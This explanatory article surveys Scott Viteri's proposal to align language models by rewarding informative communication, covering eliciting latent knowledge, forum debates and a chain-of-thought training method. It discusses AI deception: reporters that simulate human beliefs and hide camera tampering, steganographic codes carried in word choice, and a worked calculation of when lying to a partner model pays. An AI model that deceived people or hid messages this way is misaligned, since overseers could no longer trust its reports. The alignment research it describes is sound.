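# Scott Viteri's proposal to align language models by training them to communicate

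## What problem was Viteri trying to solve, and where did the idea begin?

Scott Viteri, an AI alignment researcher at Stanford University, has proposed training language models to communicate. The more a model's message helps a reader, human or machine, predict what the reader will see next, the more credit the model earns. The proposal might help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because a model that has to keep others well informed may also learn to be honest with them and understandable to them. Viteri seems never to have written a forum post devoted to the idea. The fullest informal statement is in a long comment exchange under "Nature < Nurture for AIs", a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Viteri and three co-authors turned part of the idea into a training method in a paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In this method,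 a model must answer a question from its own notes without seeing the question again.

The idea grew out of a narrower problem Viteri began working on in early 2022, which was how to get a machine to tell people things it has worked out but they haven't.

### Why a good predictor need not tell people what it knows

Developers build a language model mainly by training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They adjust the model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next, given everything before it. The penalty for each token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is one bit if p is 1/2 and three bits if p is 1/8.

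This penalty favors true sentences only to the extent that they are common in the training text. Lecture slides from Princeton (2022) give an example using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and a question from the TruthfulQA test about which investments carry no risk at all. GPT-3 recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies after a prompt in the style of a conspiracy theory, and buying a house after one in the style of a blog post. Each answer is a reasonable guess at how that kind of text would continue.

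Developers can train a model further by rewarding answers that people judge correct, but this may not teach it to tell the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a model that works out what the questioner most likely believes and says that. If the questioner's answer key contains mistakes, the model learns to repeat them. Even if the key is perfect, telling the truth and repeating the questioner's beliefs produce the same answers in training, so nothing in training favors one over the other. They produce different answers later, on questions where people are wrong or ignorant, which are the ones where an honest machine would be most useful.

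Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, called the problem of getting past this "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Multicore's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The footage would then look fine, but the predictor may represent the tampering internally, since it has to model the tampering to predict the footage.

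The Alignment Research Center (ARC) usually uses the example of a diamond in a guarded room. The diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and hacked the camera to show it still on its pedestal. Suppose developers train a "reporter", a component that takes in the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the room. If the diamond has been stolen, the *direct translator* they want would answer that it is gone. But they may instead get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and answers that the diamond is safe. ARC points out that the human simulator gives the same answers whether or not the diamond was stolen, because the observations are identical.

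ELK remains unsolved in general. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback in training is correct. Such a strategy might still produce an honest agent, but the developers could not be sure that it had. In the paper's example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Its developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but none of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would accept can then do as well in training as one that reports its own best guess.

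### Viteri's route to the problem

Viteri came to ELK from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. Viteri's résumé lists a degree in computer science and electrical engineering from MIT, then research on computer-checked proofs at Carnegie Mellon University, then doctoral work at Stanford under Clark Barrett on automated solvers and proof assistants. In January 2022 Viteri switched to alignment. The *Our People* page of Stanford's Center for AI Safety lists Viteri's topic as "AI alignment via ontology maps". An ontology here is the set of things and categories an agent uses to describe the world, and an ontology map translates one agent's description into another's.

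Viteri's training in formal methods shows in an early exchange with Christiano, found in Viteri's collected forum comments. Viteri restated ELK in terms of functions. A camera turns each state of the world into a picture, and many states produce the same picture, so a picture of happy people does not imply that anyone is happy. Viteri then suggested weighting each hidden state that could lie behind the current picture by how well the picture it would lead to matched the machine's prediction. Christiano asked how anyone would have access to the true function from world to video, and explained that ARC's own strategies add the human's model of the world, which has its own set of states. Viteri's next proposal makes that model the target of the translation.

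### An agent as three functions

In *REPL's* (2022), a short LessWrong post of February 15, Viteri borrowed a pattern from programming called the read–eval–print loop. This is the usual way to use a programming language interactively. The computer reads a line, evaluates it, prints a result and waits for the next line. Viteri similarly describes an agent X as three functions. A thermostat that records the temperature can illustrate each one.

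- **Read** takes the state of the world to an observation (S → O_X). The thermostat's sensor reduces everything in the room to one number. Many different rooms give the same number, so Read discards information.
- **Eval** takes the agent's internal state and a new observation to an updated internal state (S_X × O_X → S_X). The thermostat combines its record, "19 degrees and falling", with the new reading.
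- **Print** takes the internal state to an action (S_X → A_X). The thermostat switches the heater on.

The environment has its own transition function T, which maps its current state and the agent's action to its next state. Viteri observes that the agent and environment are symmetrical. Each side's output is the other's input, so the agent's Read is the environment's Print. The two therefore run in lockstep, each determining which branch the other follows.

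Julian Schrittwieser asked under the post how this differed from the standard formulation of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes and collects rewards. Viteri did not answer there. One visible difference is that none of the three functions is a reward, though the post allows for adding one that depends on the history of actions. The notation also has a separate name, S_X, for the world as the agent represents it. Another commenter, TLW, objected that the model lets an agent do unlimited computation in each time step without penalty. This matters for ELK because many of ARC's counterexamples depend on human simulation requiring less computation than honest translation.

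### Translating a machine's state into a person's

The follow-up post, *REPL's and ELK*, applies the notation to a human H and a strong AI M (for machine) that watch the same world. The human has a utility function U, which assigns a value to each state in S_H, the human's model of the world. U cannot score the machine's states, S_M, directly because they are of a different kind. A map F from S_M to S_H would translate a machine state s_M into a human one, which U could then score as U(F(s_M)). If F translates correctly, the machine could use human values to judge situations that only it understands.

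No one can check F by looking up what a machine state means, because that meaning is still unknown. Viteri starts instead from the idea that two concepts are the same if they behave the same under every transformation. This rule cannot be applied directly, because a function that accepts human concepts will not accept machine ones. But it suggests a test of coherence. If a machine state and a human state correspond, the states that follow from them should correspond too, so evidence for one match is also evidence for the next. Viteri compares this to matching the points of two unlabeled graphs by the pattern of arrows within each graph. In ELK, the arrows are the two agents' Eval functions.

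Training compares two routes from the same machine state s_M. The machine's observation o_M and the human's observation o_H both come from a single state of the world.

1. The machine predicts, and F translates the result: a = F(Eval_M(s_M, o_M)).
2. F translates first, and the human predicts from there: b = Eval_H(F(s_M), o_H).
3. Training adjusts F to minimize Dist(a, b) + |U(a) − U(b)|, where Dist measures the distance between two human states.

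If the machine's state consists of pressure readings and F translates it as "a storm is coming", both routes should arrive at something like "it is raining". The utility term adds a penalty when the human would judge one result better than the other, even if the two are close by the other measure.

The condition rules out some bad translations. A map that sends every machine state to one fixed human belief will usually fail, because Eval_H changes the human's belief as new observations arrive while the map's output stays the same. But a human simulator, where F(s_M) is whatever the human would believe from the footage so far, can pass. On the first route, the machine takes in the next frame, and F returns what the human would believe after seeing it. On the second, the human starts from the earlier belief and updates it after seeing the frame. Both routes end in exactly the same belief, that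 the stolen diamond is "safe". This works as long as the machine's state contains enough information to reconstruct what the human has seen.

At the time, Viteri thought the full proposal avoided the known counterexamples. But a later post, *Conversationism*, concludes that diagrams of this kind do not address the human-simulator problem, and calls that problem "basically unsolvable" for anyone trying to align a separate agent from outside.

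### The Game of Life experiment

Readers of *REPL's and ELK* objected to an earlier step. One felt that the proposal avoided the hard part by assuming that we already know how to find "the state according to the AI/human". Another questioned the second route, which requires someone to make predictions from a translated machine state. The commenter argued that real people could not do this because there is no way to give them a complete description of such a state, so developers would have to train a simulator of a human that could accept that input. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because the equation defines a training target only once both Eval functions exist in a form that a computer can run.

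When asked for a concrete setup, Viteri described an experiment that was then under way. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule depending on their neighbors. The rule serves as the transition function T, and neither agent acts. The "human" is a learned program that receives only whether most cells in each 5-by-5 square are on or off. The "AI" receives the same information for 3-by-3 squares. If the squares do not overlap, the human receives 9 bits from a 15-by-15 board and the AI receives 25. A glider, a five-cell pattern that travels across the board, can fill most of a 3-by-3 square but never most of a 5-by-5 square by itself, so the AI can detect things that the human cannot.

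The plan was to train a prediction function for each agent on its own observations, learn F between them, and run the two in lockstep. The AI would then use F to suggest better beliefs to the human. Beliefs counted as better if holding them made the human more accurate at predicting its own future observations.

Viteri appears never to have published results from the Game of Life experiment. Neither *Conversationism* nor the available forum comments report any, so the experiment is evidence of what Viteri had in mind, but not of whether F can be learned. The plan was to train F by other means and then test whether it helped the receiver predict. The later proposal keeps this test but uses it as the training reward.

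### The prize and the trouble with useful answers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for ELK proposals in January and February 2022. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists a $10,000 prize for Viteri, out of $70,000 shared among eight people. That round covered entries submitted before January 14, so Viteri's entry preceded both forum posts. An earlier comment by Viteri had also helped another winner, the researcher davidad, who wrote under the announcement that the chance of arriving at the winning idea would have been about half as large without that comment. davidad had suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of davidad's prize.

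The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in the contest and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. It gave prizes to proposals that it judged had dealt with every counterexample it had listed so far, but a prize did not mean that a proposal solved ELK. ARC later published new counterexamples to the main families of entries. Two of these concern rewarding a reporter for being useful, which is close to Viteri's yardstick.

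Developers could reward answers that help a person predict future video. In the diamond case, if the tampering holds, every future frame shows the diamond in place. A person told "the diamond is safe" will predict those frames perfectly, while someone told that it is gone and that the camera is showing a film can do no better, and may do worse if the trick is hard to follow. ARC concluded that a human simulator's answers would be more useful for this purpose than honest ones, because they describe a world that works as the person expects. Such a simulator needs more computation because it has to predict the later video, but ARC did not think this was enough to make the idea work.

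Rewarding answers that help another AI creates a different problem, because the reporter can pass information through its choice of wording, in a code that the other AI learns and people do not notice. Developers can remove variation in wording, but the reporter may still be able to encode information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

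Viteri met a similar problem while working on ontology maps. *Conversationism* describes a scheme in which a map F converts the machine's state into the human's, the human's prediction function runs, and a second map G converts the result back. Training could reduce the error to zero by making F hide the machine's state in a part of the human's beliefs that the prediction function doesn't change, such as random bits about the location of a moon of Jupiter, and making G recover it afterwards. After several attempts to prevent this, Viteri wrote of having "basically given up on the steganography story".

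Viteri came to prefer a scheme that runs in the opposite direction. F carries a human state to the machine, the machine computes, and G brings back a result to compare with the one the human would have reached alone. Viteri gives the example of a calculator, where F is typing in the numbers, G is reading the display, and the device is useful because it gives the answer you would have worked out yourself. Extended to both parties, this becomes mutual prediction, in which each agent learns to write to and read from the other. *Conversationism* applies this idea to training, and argues that raising a child on yes-or-no rewards would convey very little information and be "unkind". It suggests training a small language model to reduce its prediction error on conversations with a few chosen "parents", then adding more conversation partners. In later comments, Viteri proposed letting the model contribute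 to its own predictions by writing itself a summary to read before the next stretch of text.

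## Would models that need each other's information learn to be honest?

In the comments under *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argued that models that need each other's information would learn to be honest, because a model that misleads others will lose them as partners, along with the information it needs. In the post itself, he explains why he expected training to produce anything like cooperation.

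### Why alignment might resemble parenting

Viteri uses "nurture" to mean the training data and procedure, and "nature" to mean the hardware, learning algorithm and network design. Viteri claims that nurture matters more once an AI is capable enough, because fairly few kinds of mind work well and so competent minds end up alike. Accurate image classifiers, for example, tend to develop the same curve detectors. Values are built out of concepts (a machine that maximizes paperclips needs a concept of a paperclip), so the pressure that gives competent minds similar concepts may also give them similar values.

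Viteri imagines octopuses that invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They would first have needed computers, chip factories, global supply lines and a way to agree on prices. All of this takes cooperation among very large groups. Cooperation gets harder as a group grows, because one defector can ruin things for everyone, and larger groups also need better communication. Viteri therefore expects the octopuses to have "reasonably human values" by the time they succeed.

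Viteri thinks alignment still needs deliberate work, because computers are so fast that an AI could destroy people long before competition forced it to cooperate with anyone. Such an AI would become "smart before it becomes wise". Alignment researchers should therefore be "good parents" and find training methods that make an AI wise before it is powerful. In the post's appendix, Viteri admits a gap in the argument, since a civilization of paperclip makers might also coordinate very well. Viteri left the link between cooperation and human values to a later post.

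Other researchers have since used the same comparison. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that developers align models only after establishing their core abilities, which leaves the models without deep-rooted values and easy to misalign. They want alignment to be part of a model's development from the start. Viteri also wanted to change the main phase of training, but was wary of putting values in directly. In the comments, Viteri calls Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles, "heavy-handed", and prefers to shape how the model interacts with its surroundings.

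### The Observation–State–Action loop

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, asked in a comment on the post what raising a language model would involve. He imagined a mother who begins "How are…" and presses a button. An AI that has learned only to predict would finish her sentence with "…you doing, my sweet child?" instead of answering her.

Viteri's remedy was to divide the prompt into labeled parts and repeat these steps:

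1. Text from outside arrives in a part labeled Observation.
2. The training program opens a fresh prompt containing the State, a summary that the model wrote at the previous step. It then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that the model would have predicted the Observation better from that summary.
3. The model writes a new State and then an Action, which is its output to the world.

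The model now predicts the mother's whole sentence from its notes, and the reply goes in the Action. The penalty is −log₂ p(o_t | s_{t−1}), where o_t is the observation at step t and s_{t−1} is the previous summary. Viteri places this somewhere between reinforcement learning and ordinary prediction, since the model carries a state forward but is penalized only for poor prediction.

Viteri also expected the model's actions to make its environment more predictable. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, changes a model less when its penalty is low, so a model that steers toward predictable surroundings would tend to keep the habits that led it there. The penalty does not directly reward a good action or summary, because the model writes those words before the update, which only improves its predictions given what it wrote. Viteri acknowledged that the gradient would flow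 "indirectly", and called the effect on actions an empirical prediction that could be wrong.

### The kindergarten phase

Byrnes then asked for an example of an AI that behaves like a child in some nontrivial way, without imitating other children or needing a lot of work from programmers. Viteri answered by connecting several loops, so that each model observes messages from other language models and acts by sending messages to them. Developers also fine-tune each model (train it further) on text from the internet. Other models know things that would help it predict this text, but they may stop talking to a model that misleads them. Viteri thinks this setup creates a "selection pressure toward being a honest and efficient communicator", and calls it the kindergarten phase.

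Viteri measures communication by the number of times a message halves the receiver's uncertainty, regardless of how many symbols the sender used. If a receiver starts with eight equally likely possibilities and a message leaves two, the message has communicated two bits.

Taken literally, this definition doesn't require the message to be true. If the receiver believes a false message that names one of the eight possibilities, its uncertainty falls from three bits to zero, so a convincing lie counts as three bits of communication. The kindergarten phase avoids this problem to some extent because the receiver goes on to read the actual text. The penalty in this phase depends on log₂ p(x | m) − log₂ p(x), where m is the message and x is the text that follows. If the receiver believes a lie about x, this number is negative. So the pressure toward honesty comes from the text and covers only what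 the text reveals.

John Wentworth's LessWrong post "Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy" also treats alignment as a communication problem, but with a person sending the message and a machine receiving it. Wentworth suggests that the machine should interpret what people tell it by assuming they chose their words to be understood. Suppose an object is either a blue circle or a blue square. If a person who could have said "round" says "blue", the machine should infer that the object is the square. Wentworth can assume the sender is cooperative because the sender is the person the machine is supposed to help. In the kindergarten phase, the senders are machines, and training has to make them cooperative.

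### What a lie would cost

In an invented example, model A trains on a port's weather log and model B trains on the same town's fish-market reports. Each day, each text contains one uncertain word with eight equally likely candidates, so the penalty without help is 3 bits. The weather affects the catch, so each model's information helps the other predict its text. An honest message from the other model cuts the candidates to two, so each model's daily penalty falls by about 2 bits, to about 1 bit.

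One day A sends a message that rules out the correct word. B has come to rely on A's messages, so it gives each excluded word a probability of only 1 in 1,000. B's penalty that day is about 10 bits instead of 1.

A gains nothing directly from B's loss, but A has to predict B's messages, so it might benefit from a lie that draws a long and predictable reply. Suppose one such lie saves A 5 bits in total, but if B notices and stops writing, A loses 2 bits each remaining day. With n days left and a probability q that B notices and stops, A loses an average of 2qn bits later. The lie benefits A on average when 2qn is less than 5.

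| After the lie | A's average later loss | Does the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|
| B is sure to notice and leave, with 20 days left | 40 bits | No |
| B is sure to notice and leave, with 2 days left | 4 bits | Yes |
| B has a one-in-ten chance of noticing and leaving, with 20 days left | 4 bits | Yes |
| B leaves, but A finds an equally useful partner after 2 days | 4 bits | Yes |
| B notices but has to keep writing to A | 0 bits | Yes |
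| The two texts have nothing in common | 0 bits | Yes |

Viteri wrote that "all we need" is for the models' texts to have mutual information, meaning that each text helps to predict the other. But the example also requires that the models meet repeatedly, are free to leave and can detect lies, and that a liar can't easily find a new partner.

B's freedom to leave A helps only if B can find a better source. Suppose A lies one day in ten. Compared with receiving no message, B saves 2 bits on each of the nine honest days and loses 7 on the day A lies. B still gains an average of 1.1 bits a day, and would gain more by learning to trust A a little less. B should keep listening unless a more honest model offers the same information. Such competition might push A to be about as honest as its rivals, but no more honest than that.

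Training would also have to account for the later effects of a lie. The update after each observation reduces the penalty for that observation and doesn't account for the partner A will be without next week. To penalize A for the lie, developers could add a reward based on A's total results over many days, or repeatedly copy the models that did best over a long period. Viteri's comments don't include either step.

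Some lies would still go unpunished. The false report in the ELK diamond example would, because nothing the receiver sees later contradicts it. The threat of silence also weakens as one side comes to know more than the other. If A knows far more than B, B's messages may save A only a tiny fraction of a bit, so A has little to lose by misleading B. People could be in B's position with a very capable AI.

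### Objections in the comments

Byrnes doubted that a model trained to predict would steer toward predictable text. In the counterexample Byrnes gave under *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, 99.9% of the training strings continue with "AB" and ten random characters. The other 0.1% continue with "A" and a long run of C's. A model that steered toward predictable text would write C after "A", since everything after that is certain. Byrnes pointed out that a model trained to predict would instead predict B with 99.9% confidence. If each random character is equally likely to be any of 26 letters, the ten characters add 47 bits to the penalty, but the model can't avoid this in training because its guess doesn't affect the text that comes next.

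Viteri agreed that a pure predictor would choose B. The claim was about the structured prompt, which keeps actions apart from observations. There, an action can change what the model reads next and so reduce its later prediction error. But the update still doesn't credit the action for that reduction. Byrnes's objection therefore holds against the loop as Viteri described it, and an explicit reward for useful actions would be the obvious way to answer it.

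Another commenter, tailcalled, asked whether the simplest way for a model to make its environment predictable would be to break its own sensors. Viteri replied, "Do LLM's learn to break their sensors?" The fact that ordinary language models don't do this is weak evidence, because they have no way to affect their training text, and Viteri was proposing to give them one. The kindergarten phase has a better defense than the single loop, because a model can't make the internet text easier to predict if its developers choose that text. It could still push its partners toward dull, repetitive messages. The defense would also fail if developers adopted another idea that Viteri floated in the same discussion, letting a capable model request what it reads, because the model could then request easy text.

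Byrnes also noted that children say "I'm hungry" when they are hungry, whereas a predictor says it in situations where other people would. If developers gave the predictor an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal wouldn't help it predict what it sees and hears. Viteri offered the kindergarten phase partly in reply to this example, but didn't explain how it would lead a model to report its own condition. A partner would reward such a report only if it helped the partner predict its own text. Knowing another model's plans wouldn't help it predict tomorrow's fish prices, for example. A model could therefore learn to be honest about the weather without learning to be honest about itself. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because people most want honest reports of what a model knows and intends.

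Byrnes also objected to the comparison with childhood, because models that start from internet text imitate people, whereas children with no exposure to language can invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Viteri thought transformers could invent a language too. Developers could first train them on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding an input that makes a program produce a given output, and then let them exchange messages. Such models might well communicate in Viteri's sense, but nothing in this training would favor a language that people could read.

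The longest disagreement was about sociopaths. Byrnes had known a couple of high-functioning ones who communicated as much as anybody, and he "strongly" disagreed that communication leads to prosocial behavior. Viteri replied that selection removes sociopathy to the extent that it reduces communication in the surrounding group, for example through dishonesty or violence. He was not concerned about sociopaths who don't reduce communication. When Byrnes pointed out that sociopathy has not disappeared among humans, Viteri answered that a sociopath may start a company that benefits others. He admitted that it is hard to know which traits help a whole group communicate, "which makes my theory conveniently hard to test".

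This reply changes what selection is supposed to act on. The kindergarten phase pressures each model to reduce its own penalty and doesn't measure how well the group communicates. A model could keep all its partners well informed and use what it learned from them to harm someone outside the group, without increasing its own penalty.

Byrnes finally asked what would happen if someone copied a sociopath's brain into an AI, gave it a humanlike body and raised it in a loving family. Viteri agreed that it could grow up to be a sociopath and that it "might last long enough to destroy humans". He then narrowed the post's thesis to the claim that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence, which he did not specify. Byrnes responded that personality depends substantially on genes and very little on parenting, and that cruel people can be extremely competent. He gave the example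 of the physicist William Shockley, who started a successful company while being "awful to everyone". Viteri did not reply to these points.

### A test with one speaker and one listener

Viteri reports no experiments in the discussion. A picture attached to the kindergarten comment showed models exchanging messages, but only as an illustration, with no fine-tuning. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri said the next post would probably contain concrete research proposals, but that post seems never to have appeared. The comments do link to a proposal. Viteri likens it to Toolformer, which teaches a language model to use tools such as calculators, because both train a model to predict text in a modified prompt.

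Other researchers have tested a simpler incentive to communicate. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) observes that language models, unlike people, "derive no utility from communication". In its experiments, a speaker model, which stands in for a child, writes a summary for a more mature listener model whose weights stay fixed. The speaker earns a reward when the listener can use the summary to answer a question correctly. The researchers wanted to know whether this would help the speaker learn grammar, as talking to adults may help a child.

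*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* first found that the reward depended on grammar, since the listener did worse when its input was ungrammatical. But none of the paper's training experiments improved the speaker's grammatical ability. Similarly, a reward could favor honesty without being enough to teach it. In the fish-market example, a lie adds 9 bits to B's penalty, so a signal exists, but A might not learn from it.

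The experiment doesn't test Viteri's selection argument. Its speaker doesn't need anything from the listener, and the listener can't leave or switch to another speaker. The speaker also gains nothing by lying, because it does well only when the listener does. This makes the setup safer than the kindergarten phase in one respect, because credit for a useful message goes directly to the model that wrote it and doesn't depend on whether a partner keeps talking.

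## How does the training method work?

In the training method that Viteri eventually published, a single model writes a message and then must answer a question from it. The message is the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before its answer. The kindergarten phase relied on several models and the threat of losing partners, but in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) use no partners and reward the model directly for being informative. Unlike the Observation–State–Action loop, this method directly trains the model to write more helpful messages.

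*Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, an earlier version of the paper, defines informativeness as how much a sender helps a receiver predict. In the published method, the same weights serve as the sender while the model writes and as the receiver while it answers.

### One training step

In a Markov process, what happens next depends only on the present state. In a Markovian language model, the chain of thought serves as that state. A function u takes the question and produces a chain of thought, and a second function, π, assigns probabilities to answers given only that chain of thought. The function u resembles Eval in Viteri's earlier notation, which combined an internal state with a new observation, but here the state is ordinary text, so people can read it without learning an ontology map.

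A training step for one question goes as follows:

1. The program picks a question q with a known answer, ans. It puts an instruction, CoT_init, before the question, telling the model how many tokens it has to work through the problem.
2. The model writes a chain of thought up to that limit. The limit is 100 tokens for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and 150 for sums of fifteen numbers.
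3. The program removes the question. The model then sees only its chain of thought, and the program computes the probability it gives to the known answer.
4. A frozen copy of the original model writes its own chain of thought, CoT′, for the same question. The program scores the known answer from that text too and subtracts the result.

In one of the paper's examples, the question was a sum that begins 1 + 47 + 35 and comes to 761. Late in training, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, wrote out every running total (48, 83, 141 and so on) and ended with 761. The frozen copy wrote advice, such as adding the numbers in groups, but never added any of them. Someone who hadn't seen the question could get the answer from Llama's text but not from the frozen copy's, and the training rewards that difference.

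### How much a message is worth

Viteri and colleagues define the informativeness reward as

R_θ = ln π_θ(ans | CoT) − ln π′(ans | CoT′)

where θ stands for the model's current weights, the prime marks the frozen copy, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.05 after the frozen copy's text and 0.80 after the trained model's text. The second probability is 16 times the first, so the reward is ln 16, or about 2.77 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which equals 4 bits.

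Each bit doubles the probability of the right answer, so four bits raise it from 0.05 to 0.80. Each doubling corresponds to one halving of the receiver's uncertainty, which is what Viteri counts. If the right answer is one of 20 equally likely candidates, its probability is 0.05. Four halvings reduce 20 to 1.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80.

A misleading chain of thought earns a negative reward. If it lowers the right answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.0125, for example, the reward is −2 bits. But errors in the dataset's answer key make the reward less reliable.

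The reward also combines improvements in writing the text and in reading it, because the trained model does both. Suppose the frozen copy in the example would give the answer a probability of 0.40 after reading the trained model's text. Then 3 of the 4 bits come from better text, and the fourth comes from the trained model making better use of that text.

The logarithm matters most when the answer is long. The team also trains on Wikipedia, where the model reads 200 tokens, writes 50 and then predicts the next 100. If it gives each of those 100 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Raising each token's probability to 0.6 raises the passage's probability to only about 10⁻²², so a reward based on the probability itself would barely change, while the log-probability rises by 18 nats. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues compared several such rewards in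 *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) and found that only log-probability worked well for both short and long answers, though their models could still see the question when answering.

### Turning scores into new weights

The program samples several chains of thought for the same question and compares their scores. This follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method introduced in 2024. As *OR Else* (2026) explains, GRPO does not need a critic, a separate network that estimates how good a response is. It instead compares each sample's score with the scores of the other samples.

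Each sample's *advantage* is its reward minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05 after four sampled chains of thought, and 0.05 after the frozen copy's text. The rewards are 4, 2, 2 and 0 bits, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the best chain of thought more likely and the worst less likely.

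The frozen copy's score does not affect these advantages. If its text had given the answer a probability of 0.10, every reward and the average would have been 1 bit lower. The baseline lets the reward measure informativeness, but here it does not change what the model learns.

Subtracting the frozen copy's score matters in another version the team tried, which compares each reward with a moving average of earlier ones. Those rewards come from different questions, and the subtraction partly corrects for some questions being easier than others. A third version, expert iteration, learns only from texts whose reward is at least one standard deviation above the moving average.

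Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the advantages only to change what the model writes. *REAL* (2026) points out that the usual derivation assumes the reward does not depend on the model's weights. A human grader's score for a text, for example, stays the same when the weights change. Here the model grades itself, so changing the weights also changes the score of a text it has already written.

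The average reward for a question is the sum, over all possible chains of thought, of u_θ(CoT | q) × R_θ. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = E[ R_θ ∇ln u_θ(CoT | q) + ∇ln π_θ(ans | CoT) ]

Here J is the average reward, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E is an average over the texts the model writes. The frozen copy's score doesn't depend on θ, so it doesn't appear in the part with π_θ.

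The part of the gradient with u_θ trains the writer by making high-scoring texts more likely. In practice, the program replaces R_θ with the advantage. The part with π_θ trains the reader by making the right answer more likely after the text it was given. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use the same two-part gradient and compare the reader's part to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on correct answers.

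Every text in the batch counts equally in training the reader, including the bad ones. VeriFree, a related method, rewards the probability of the answer instead of its logarithm. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this weights the reader's learning from each text by that probability, so a text that gives the answer a probability of 0.05 counts one-sixteenth as much as one that gives it 0.80. In Viteri's method, the reader practices guessing the right answer even from text that hardly helps. Because the reader doesn't see the question, it can learn little from such text beyond which answers are common in the dataset.

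### The penalty for unusual writing

A model that writes to itself could develop a private code. To discourage this, the program adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

0.1 × D_KL(u_θ(· | q, CoT_init) ‖ u′(· | q, CoT_init))

The penalty grows as the trained model's writing moves away from what the frozen copy would write for the same question. If the trained model gives a probability of 0.9 to a token that the frozen copy gives only 0.001, that adds about 5.9 nats to the divergence, or 0.59 after multiplying by 0.1. Gibberish consists of many such tokens, so it receives a large penalty.

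The team also explains the penalty in terms of coding. The quantity −log u′(CoT | q) is the length of the message needed to send the chain of thought to someone who already has the frozen model and the question. An invented code takes a longer message than familiar phrasing. The KL divergence subtracts the natural variety in the model's own writing from this length, so it doesn't penalize a text just for being long.

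The penalty is much smaller for a code made of ordinary words than for gibberish. Suppose a text has four places where the frozen copy is equally likely to write "start" or "begin". A trained model could use these four choices to signal one of 16 possible answers. Each fixed choice adds ln 2 to the divergence, so the total is 2.77 nats, or 0.28 after weighting. Stating the right answer openly would add the same amount if the frozen copy were equally likely to state each of the 16, so the penalty wouldn't steer training toward the open statement over the hidden one.

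Viteri and colleagues also rely on gradient descent to discourage codes. This is plausible because a pretrained model can already interpret "the answer is 12" but would have to learn what a pattern of synonyms means. An open statement is therefore useful from the first step of training. But the writer and reader share weights and train together, so both could adapt to a code if one began to form. A reader with fixed weights would make this harder.

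The training setup limits changes to the model in other ways too. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. It also scales down any update whose gradient is too large.

### Text as a bottleneck

Viteri and colleagues compare their model to an autoencoder, a neural network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct the input from that layer's output. The narrow layer forces the network to keep only what matters. In their model, the chain of thought serves as the narrow layer, and the model has to predict the answer from it instead of reconstructing the question.

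The comparison fits the Wikipedia task best, since the model has to condense 200 tokens of text into 50. After training, Llama began its notes on an article about apoptosis (programmed cell death) with a general remark, then wrote "Compressed text:" and restated the article's definition. The frozen copy wrote that the article's style was formal and technical.

The 150-token limit on the chain of thought forces less compression on the arithmetic task, because a sum of fifteen numbers fits easily within it. The model could copy the whole question into its chain of thought, but it would then have to add fifteen numbers without writing out any steps when answering, which is much harder than copying a total. The chain of thought is useful here because it gives the model room to do the calculation.

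The model could also skip the calculation and write only the answer. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) warn that if the text alone has to determine the answer from the start of training, it may simply reveal the answer. Viteri's reward does not prevent this. If the model could work out 761 before it started writing, "the answer is 761" would score as well as the full list of running totals.

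Wang and colleagues instead leave the question in place and block the answer tokens from attending to it. They report that this gives better accuracy and faithfulness than removing the question. However, the model still attends to the question when it computes its internal representations of the chain of thought, so those representations can carry information about the question that isn't in the words. Viteri's reader computes its own representations from the words alone, so a person can inspect everything it receives.

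Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a more exact way to describe what this guarantees. They call a chain of thought *complete* if, once you have it, knowing the question doesn't help you predict the model's answer any better. Removing the question makes the chain of thought complete. They call a chain of thought *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, which depends on how well training works. The frozen copy's advice about addition is complete, because the reader sees nothing else, but it isn't sufficient.

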